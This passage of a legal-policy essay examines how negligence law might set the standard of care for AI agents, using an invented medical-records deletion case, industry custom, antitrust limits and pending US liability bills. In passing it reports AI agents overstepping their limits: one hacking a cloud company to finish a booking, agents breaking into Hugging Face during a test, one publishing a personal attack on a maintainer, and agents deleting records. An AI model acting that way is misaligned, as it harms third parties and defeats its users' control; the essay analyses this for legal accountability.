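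The case of the cloud company and its customers might not reach the question of the standard of care. Singapore courts require a sufficiently close relationship between the parties before they recognise a duty, and some members worried that holding Y responsible would create a duty to the whole world. Others replied that companies like Y intend mass use of their products and routinely repair security flaws after release. Choi describes a modern tendency among American courts to recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks, so they would more often reach the question of reasonable care, at least where the loss is not purely financial.

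The group assumed that a duty existed and asked what each party could have done within its own control. Beyond basic training and testing, it wanted the developer to tell others how reliably the model asked for confirmation, and it wanted Y to add controls if tests showed the assistant ignoring instructions or taking illegal shortcuts. The supplier of the browser tool was in an easier position because its tool had carried out the action the model selected.

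Members proposed judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", since Y sold the assistant to the general public. Her instruction to ask first was a sensible precaution, and watching the agent constantly would have been a heavy burden. If Y argued that the cloud company, as the victim, had contributed to its own loss, the company could respond that its "industry-standard" security measures followed the custom of its trade. Members also asked whether websites should now guard against agents, for example with the puzzles that many sites use to block automated visitors.

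The group broadly agreed that a party with too few safeguards would fall below the standard, but found it hard to say how many were enough. Some members would expect developers to deal only with general risks and leave the rest to companies closer to the user. Others thought developers had the most control and should do more. A court could not settle this disagreement just by looking at what companies do, because a developer and a deployer may each follow the custom of its own trade while assuming the other is handling the risk.

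The members disagreed most about actions that nobody expected. One view was that the usual rule, which requires only that the type of harm be foreseeable, would cover most cases. A company that runs a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee that the agent will lose money. Some members went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so a company that gives one more freedom accepts that risk. Others thought hacking was such an extreme step for a personal assistant that the losses might be too remote. They also doubted it was enough to foresee surprises in general without foreseeing a defined type of harm.

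The second group's position has become harder to defend. The paper dates from May 2026, and two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents were taking a hacking test, while Alice's agent was booking a class, but a developer can no longer easily say that an agent breaking into another company's servers to finish a task is an unimaginable type of harm.

The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care, in which case the victims could not win compensation in negligence. Members considered strict liability for a defined set of companies, where one might pay the victim first and then recover shares from the others. Supporters wanted to spare victims a technical dispute about fault. Critics feared open-ended losses, careless users, and a rule that treated well-tested agents the same as untested ones. Possible compromises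 included limiting the rule to high-risk uses, capping damages, or presuming fault unless the company disproved it.

### Comparing an agent with other agents

Kolt looks to the law of human agents for a standard of care. The American Law Institute's restatement requires an agent to act with the care "normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances", and requires more care from agents with special skills. By analogy, a specialised AI agent would face a higher standard than a general-purpose one doing the same work. Kolt warns that rich developers such as OpenAI and Google might therefore avoid building specialised agents, leaving the work to smaller companies whose products are less safe.

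It is too early to test that prediction. OpenAI sells a specialised coding agent, Codex, but no court has yet held such a product to a higher standard, so the company has had no penalty to avoid. Specialised agents may be more profitable, and a rule that holds them to a higher standard would partly reflect what buyers pay for.

The phrase "normally exercised" raises a bigger problem, because it would make industry practice the measure. If most agents occasionally delete the wrong files, an agent that does so might count as normal. The result also depends on whether the agent is compared with other agents or with people, since a human clerk who erased a customer's entire archive without asking would look careless in almost any office. Doing better than a human should not be enough to show reasonable care either. Herbosch argues that a doctor can be negligent in using an outdated AI system,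 even one that outperforms human doctors, if a better one was reasonably available.

A court would in any case have to judge the company's conduct, because software cannot be careless in law. Another part of the restatement, which Kolt also discusses, fits that task better because it makes a principal liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. For a company running an AI agent, this would cover choosing the product, assigning its tasks and monitoring it. Kolt would divide responsibility among companies according to their ability to prevent the harm and their resources to pay for it. The ability to prevent harm is relevant to negligence, but a company's wealth does not show that it was careless, even though it is a reason to make the company pay.

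### Checking for required features

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that would depend less on what companies usually do. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together. A developer would meet the standard if its agent had four features:

- It describes any high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include ones that are irreversible, affect outsiders, cost a significant amount or have legal consequences.
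- It shows its sources and its uncertainty when someone may rely on its advice.
- It checks periodically that it is still working toward the user's goal.
- It keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals.

Under this standard, an expert could examine the software, the logs and the screens that users see, and report whether the features were there. The court would not have to judge whether a model's output was reasonable. If a company had kept poor records, the court could draw conclusions against it. This would partly address Selbst's concern about secrecy, because a company would gain less by having nothing to disclose.

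Some of this already exists in Claude Code and Codex, as Yao notes, but those products mainly control technical risks such as running a command. Yao wants agents to stop before legally important steps too, such as signing a contract or publishing an accusation. In one case Yao discusses, a software maintainer reported that an agent had written and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had not reviewed the post.

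The proposal's weakness is that a product can have a required feature that is useless. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did when asked to approve them. Depending on how a court read the first requirement, a company using the automated check could fail while one relying on human approval passed. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that users may get used to confirmation requests. An early checklist could also outlast the evidence for it, as the advice on changing passwords did.

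Yao's proposal accounts for users who choose to let an agent work alone. An informed and specific choice could reduce the damages they recover, but it would not excuse a design that let the agent publish false accusations. The user's choice should count even less against an outsider who never agreed to it. The proposal would probably work best as a list of questions for an expert witness, followed by evidence of how often each feature prevented harm.

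### One deletion under four states of practice

An invented case shows how much industry practice could change the outcome of a lawsuit. A company stores records for small medical clinics and uses an agent to delete old files. The agent mistakes a clinic's current records for an outdated copy and permanently deletes them. Rebuilding them from paper costs the clinic $400,000. The clinic argues that an employee should have had to approve each permanent deletion. The agent made about twelve each working day, and checking each one would have taken three minutes, or 150 hours a year. At $40 an hour, that would have cost $6,000 a year.

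Under Hand's formula, the result depends on how likely the accident was and how many bad deletions a busy employee would notice. The parties' experts disagree about both.

| | Clinic's expert | Storage company's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a deletion each year | 5% | 2% |
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Share an employee would catch | 60% | 25% |
| Loss avoided each year | $12,000 | $2,000 |
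| Cost of the approval step | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Negligent to omit it? | Yes | No |

Jurors who took the midpoint of both estimates would find a 3.5% chance and a 42.5% catch rate. The step would then save $5,950 a year, almost exactly what it costs. The clinic must prove that negligence is more likely than not, so it would lose a tie. In a case this close, evidence of what other companies do could decide the verdict.

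| State of practice | Clinic's best evidence | Company's best evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No custom | Some competitors use the step, so it is feasible | Others don't, and experts disagree about it | Uncertain |
| Most firms use the step | The company left out a normal precaution | It had a substitute that worked as well | Clinic favoured |
| Most firms omit the step | Earlier accidents; a cheaper version of the step | It was no worse than its competitors | Company favoured, but not safe |
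| A voluntary standard requires the step | Experts had recommended it before the accident | The standard was optional and few firms followed it | Clinic favoured |

If the industry has no custom, the jury has little to go on except the experts' estimates and the company's own documents. An engineer's message asking for an approval step could matter more than anything competitors did.

If most storage companies use the approval step, jurors may reason that businesses would not keep paying for something useless. Raising their estimate of the catch rate from 42.5% to 50% would be enough to justify the step, because it would then save $7,000, more than its $6,000 cost. The company can reply that competitors adopted the step to satisfy an insurer, but it would do better to show that it had a good substitute. If an automated check already stopped 89% of bad deletions, the rate Anthropic measured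 for dangerous commands, the expected loss would fall from $14,000 to $1,540, and a $6,000 approval step could not be worthwhile.

If most companies omit the step, jurors may lower their estimate instead. At a catch rate of 35%, the step saves only $4,900. The clinic's best response is to propose a cheaper step, since the claimant chooses which missing precaution to complain about. It could propose that the agent ask only before erasing everything it holds for a customer, which happens twice a week. Over fifty weeks, that would take five hours and cost $200. Even on the company's own estimates, it would avoid $2,000 in losses if the costly mistakes are of this kind. The clinic could add that the PocketOS deletion had made the danger public, which would make the whole trade look careless, much as the tug owners without radios did to Hand.

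The company's position is stronger if the clinic understood the risk when it bought the service, for example if it chose a cheap plan without human checks over a more expensive one with them. Competitors' practice would then be some evidence of what clinics were willing to pay for.

A voluntary standard would serve as evidence, as Hurwitz and Lu predict, and would help the clinic most if it was published before the accident and covered this kind of deletion. Jurors might also trust a standards committee more than either side's hired expert. But the standard would help the company instead if it had installed the approval step and a tired employee had clicked "approve". The clinic would then have to argue that twelve requests a day were too many to review properly. If a safety statute required the step and the company had left it out, the clinic could usually prove breach without any of these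 estimates.

All of this assumes that the clinic can sue in negligence. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, writes that tort law does not generally make developers pay for economic injuries caused by bad code, and a court might treat the storage company the same way. The clinic would then have to rely on its contract. If the contract promised only "good industry practice" and most competitors omitted the step, the clinic could lose because the company had followed industry custom.

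A patient could be in a different position. Suppose the clinic's record of a drug allergy was lost with the rest, and a doctor prescribed the drug before anyone rebuilt the file. The patient would have a physical injury and no contract with the storage company. The company might argue that the doctor should have asked about allergies, but it could not argue that the patient had accepted the storage trade's usual level of care.

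## How the standard can be influenced

In the case of the lost clinic records, evidence about other storage companies' practices could decide the verdict. Anyone who can change those practices, or what a jury learns about them, therefore has some influence over the standard of care. Companies have the most direct influence and need nobody's permission to use it. Legislatures could make industry practice almost irrelevant, but none of the main bills before Congress has become law.

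### Adopting, publishing and certifying safeguards

A company influences the standard whenever it adds a precaution that works. One company can't make a custom alone, but it shows that the precaution is feasible, as the plasma centres did in the case against the blood bank. If competitors copy it, a claimant may be able to prove a custom. A company can also weaken the case for a practice by replacing it. Anthropic made it harder to argue that a careful company must ask before each command when it replaced routine approval requests in Claude Code with an automated check.

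Publishing the evidence matters almost as much. Because Anthropic published the results of its experiment on approval requests, an expert can now use them against a company that relies on tired reviewers.

Documentation can help the company too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce a company's exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get. But regulators require nuclear operators to keep many of those records, while an AI developer can often choose whether to run a test whose results might embarrass it.

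Certification adds an outsider's opinion, which is worth more if the outsider is independent. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading laboratories founded many of the main testing organisations. Some probably still own shares in their old employers, and the organisations depend on the laboratories for access to models. Ramakrishnan cites METR as a group with such staff. These ties don't prevent criticism, since the nonprofit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in relies heavily on METR's report. But a claimant's lawyer could fairly raise the ties when a company presents a certificate.

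### What competitors may agree on

Competitors could create a custom most quickly by agreeing on one, but antitrust law limits such agreements. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

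Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They will have to prove there was an agreement, because competitors who independently decide to do the same thing have not broken the law.

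Sellers could more easily defend an agreement on a particular safeguard than an agreement on speed. If they agreed that an agent must stop before erasing everything it holds for a customer, buyers would lose very little and the safety reason would be obvious. An agreement never to sell agents that act without human approval would be riskier, because some buyers want such agents and an automated check may protect them better than human approval would.

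American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that companies could not lawfully impose on each other. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

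Congress has created a similar exception before. A 2015 statute lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. A draft AI bill from June 2026, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would extend that protection. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the extension would run through 2035. The protection would probably not cover a report that an agent had deleted a customer's files by mistake, because there was no attack. A similar rule for agents' failures would help companies learn about dangers without having to agree on a response.

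Standards bodies give competitors a lawful place to work together, but antitrust law applies there too. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, faced a proposal to approve plastic conduit in the national electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that writes the code and vote against the proposal, which failed 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying protected from antitrust liability. Sellers of agents that rely on human approval would take a similar antitrust risk if they packed a committee to keep automated checks out of a standard.

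### Researchers, victims and expert witnesses

Researchers influence the standard mostly by affecting what a court finds companies knew and could have done. After someone publishes an attack on a browser agent, or a test showing that reviewers miss most dangerous commands, a company will find it hard to claim it did not know of the problem. Reports of accidents have the same effect. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents and publish safety frameworks.

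These laws mainly concern catastrophes, so they will rarely lead to a report about something like a cancelled boiler repair. They could matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, however. As Ramakrishnan notes, the California and New York statutes cover models that commit serious crimes without human oversight, such as very large thefts. A developer that has published a plan for preventing such conduct can hardly argue that it was unforeseeable.

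A claimant still needs an expert to explain the research to a jury, and experts with ties to the laboratories may be reluctant to testify against the industry. Ramakrishnan proposes letting some claimants reach a jury without an expert. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by stealing or by encouraging a user's suicide, jurors could infer that its developer had been careless. The idea builds on *res ipsa loquitur*, an old rule for accidents that don't normally happen unless someone was negligent. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. The developer would then raise industry practice in its defence, and the claimant wouldn't have to investigate it first.

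Ramakrishnan also wants courts to widen the duty of care. If a badly tested sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer usually can't recover the loss under negligence law because it is purely financial. Ramakrishnan suggests that developers should have a duty to prevent agents from doing things that would be serious wrongs if a person did them. Such a duty could matter to Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters someone's database, damaging nothing but forcing the owner to pay for an investigation, and says tort law currently offers no remedy.

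Victims can also choose cases that might produce a useful ruling. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into one week to release a model before a Google product. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. The case is about a chatbot, but a decision on how much testing was enough would also matter to developers of agents.

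A defendant can prevent such a ruling by settling, as Character.AI did in January 2026 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and other cases. In *Garcia*, a federal judge in Florida had refused to dismiss a mother's claim over her son's suicide and had treated the chatbot as a product. Companies have most reason to settle when the facts are worst for them, so the cases that reach a verdict may not be typical.

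### The American Law Institute

The American Law Institute is influential because judges often adopt its wording when their own state has no settled rule. In October 2024 it began the project *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. Such projects usually take several years, and both the institute's council and its members must approve the final text.

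The institute's restatements mostly summarise decided cases, while its principles can recommend rules where there are few cases to summarise. This makes the principles useful for AI agents but also gives the drafters more freedom to follow their own preferences. If the drafters endorsed a list of current safeguards, the text could help preserve those safeguards after they were outdated. A rule about how to weigh industry practice, like section 13 of the torts restatement, would probably last longer.

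### The White House accord

The president can change what the largest companies do without a new statute. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (law firm Arnold & Porter, "What's In A Name?", November 2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

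The six companies in the accord make up much of the small group that builds the most powerful models, so the accord could create a common practice within months. In the case of the shattered bathtub door, landlords took about two decades to develop one. A developer without an auditor in 2027 would have to explain why, even if it had not signed the accord. The commitments are voluntary, so breaking one would not be negligence per se. The accord's effect would depend largely on what the January standards require and whether the public can read them.

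The accord will probably have less effect on ordinary accidents. An audit of a developer's internal controls would be relevant if an agent escaped from a test environment, but it would be little help to a jury in deciding whether a property company should have let an agent cancel repairs. There is also little time to find out which controls work, which increases the risk of lock-in.

### Settlements with attorneys general

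State attorneys general can influence the standard by settling with one company on published terms that other companies then study, as the FTC did in data security. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. The state said the company had advertised an error rate that was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about the software's accuracy and limits, and no court decided how accurate such software had to be.

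If California and OpenAI settled over the Hugging Face break-in, the terms might become the most detailed public account of how a developer should contain a dangerous test. But a company has a reason to accept measures it already planned and resist expensive ones, and a state may prefer terms it can announce quickly. Settlements are therefore better evidence of which precautions are feasible than of which are sufficient.

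### Safe harbours that expire

Ohio and Texas already give legal protection to companies that follow certain frameworks. Agents are improving so quickly that a safe harbour designed for one generation of them could be badly out of date within two years. A legislature could reduce this risk by making the protection expire unless a regulator reviewed the evidence and renewed it.

Expiry dates make the protection less valuable to companies, which may hesitate to pay for compliance that counts only briefly. Regulators may also renew a framework out of habit. Until the expiry date, a victim can lose a lawsuit because the company followed a rule already widely known to be weak.

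Congress could shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclose how they trained and evaluated their models, as Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act proposes (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*). The bill concerns AI that professionals use, on the theory that a doctor or lawyer with this information can judge when to rely on the tool. This reasoning fits the bookshop's case poorly, because the owner would never have seen the disclosure.

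### Independent verification bodies

Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organisations, argues that courts set standards too late and without the necessary expertise. It gives the example of a juror who must decide whether a company chose reasonable safeguards ten years earlier, when the field was new and confused. Fathom wants experts to update the standards constantly, so that companies know in advance what is expected. It admits that this is hard to reconcile with giving injured people a chance to be heard in court.

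California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, shows how the two goals conflict. State-approved private bodies would certify developers, and an early version of the bill protected certified developers from some claims for injury and property damage. With that protection, a certificate could decide a lawsuit, whereas today it would be one piece of evidence.

Two federal bills also rely on private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 (*Congress moves at tech pace*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Neither approach depends on a lawsuit, so either could prevent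 some accidents.

The main objection is that a verifier that depends on its customers may be reluctant to fail them. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This condition would rule out a bonus for a good report, but a laboratory could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Having a regulator assign evaluators would be safer, though the regulator would need staff who could judge the evaluators' work.

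### Strict liability and the SAFE AI Act

Strict liability would reduce the importance of custom more than any of these measures. If the bookshop's owner did not have to prove carelessness, it would hardly matter that every seller let its agents cancel repairs.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues report that the Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would be an example. Under such a rule, OpenAI would gain little by proving that other laboratories had the same problem.

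The bookshop is a harder case because the company that sold the maintenance agent may not have developed the model, and the agent was supposed to cancel duplicate repairs. A court would have to decide whether cancelling the wrong repair was an "unintended action" or a mistake in an intended one. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to take effect. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill's requirements as a floor, so states could adopt stricter ones.

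The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a narrower model law. It would apply only when a very powerful general-purpose model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer could not argue that the model had acted on its own, or use contracts to make smaller companies pay. The institute reasons that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. None of the accidents described so far would meet these thresholds, so they would remain negligence cases in which industry custom still counts.

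In early September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The plan would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). To judge whether a developer's steps were reasonable, an official would need some idea of normal practice, so industry custom would still matter.

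At the end of the month, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that people misuse. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). In October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

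### The case against relying on lawsuits

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits over AI but thinks lawsuits alone are inadequate and in some respects perverse. One reason is that liability discourages companies from looking for danger. If a developer tests an agent and finds that it sometimes deletes the wrong files, the test report can help a claimant prove causation and may support punitive damages, while a company that never ran the test has no such report. This disincentive is especially worrying for AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

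Kierans and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that good records protect a careful developer. Both conclusions can be right, depending on what a test finds. If the fault is cheap to fix, the record is excellent evidence of care, but if it is expensive to fix, or nobody knows how to fix it, the company would rather not have the record. Liability is therefore most likely to discourage research into the problems that outsiders most need to hear about.

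Ramakrishnan's other reason is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing between three safety programmes to prevent an accident that would cause $200 billion in damage. The table shows the expected costs calculated from his figures, assuming that victims always sue and can prove causation.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of accident | Company's expected cost, strict liability | Company's expected cost, if a court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care | Expected cost to everyone |
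|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company does best with the basic programme, because it can lose at most $5 billion however large the accident. Under negligence, it does best with the advanced programme if that is enough to avoid liability. This partly supports Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, which is best for everyone, the company would again choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Neither rule leads the company to choose the comprehensive programme, which is a good argument for requiring it in advance.

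Lawsuits after an accident can even lead developers to take more risks. A developer that expects one disaster to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it may release something riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, objects that negligence cannot deal with failures that no known precaution would have prevented, because a court would have nothing to call careless. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent, and that jurors are unlikely to sympathise with a developer that says it could neither predict nor control its product. He may be right about extreme cases, but with an ordinary scheduling agent, a jury could easily find a small remaining risk reasonable, and the bookshop's owner would then bear the loss.

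Weil also points out that a claimant must show that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury, which is difficult if the precaution was more testing. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when a defendant was clearly careless. He also accepts that lawsuits can uncover evidence nobody would otherwise have seen, as private lawsuits have done before car recalls.

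These replies give good reasons to keep tort law, and the Future of Life Institute would also leave existing negligence claims in place. But the replies do not solve the problem of companies that cannot pay, and it is hard to see how any compensation rule could.

Ramakrishnan suggests several changes legislatures could make. A developer that harmed someone might pay extra damages if it had failed to look for the danger, disclose it or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, a developer and its directors might face penalties if they had failed to take a precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that could have prevented the harm.

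Under that last proposal, a single careful competitor could set the benchmark, whereas a claimant today usually has to show that a practice is fairly common. Good precautions might spread faster, but companies would have a reason to copy a competitor's safeguard before anyone knew whether it worked. A rich developer could also adopt expensive safeguards partly to burden smaller rivals. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough and wants government officials or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

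### Who writes the rules

Advance regulation also has a weakness, because legislators will need the companies' help to write it. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic called these "sensible policies" that it had been promoting since June.

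Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. A company can sincerely believe in a rule that also benefits it, so the best check is to compare the rule with alternatives written by people with no product to sell.

Overriding state law would matter to accident victims if it covered negligence claims. The June draft in the House would suspend, for three years, state laws on developing the most powerful models but preserve product liability and other general law, according to the American Action Forum, so the bookshop's owner could still sue. But during those three years, states could not require developers to test or evaluate such models in particular ways, so claimants would have fewer official standards to cite.

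Companies can also influence a standard in less obvious ways. They can send engineers to every committee meeting, supply most of the test data, and propose requirements that their products already meet. The conduct in *Allied Tube* was unusually blatant, and antitrust law does not forbid a company from being the best-prepared member of a committee. Consumer groups, insurers and businesses that use agents can counter this influence by joining the committees, but few of them can spare an engineer for several years.

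On 16 September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), also called for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. Government standards can also become outdated, as OSHA's chemical limits did, and officials would still depend on companies for much of their information. Requiring companies to hand over their test results and accident reports would help officials write better standards, and would give claimants' experts evidence to use if those standards proved too weak.
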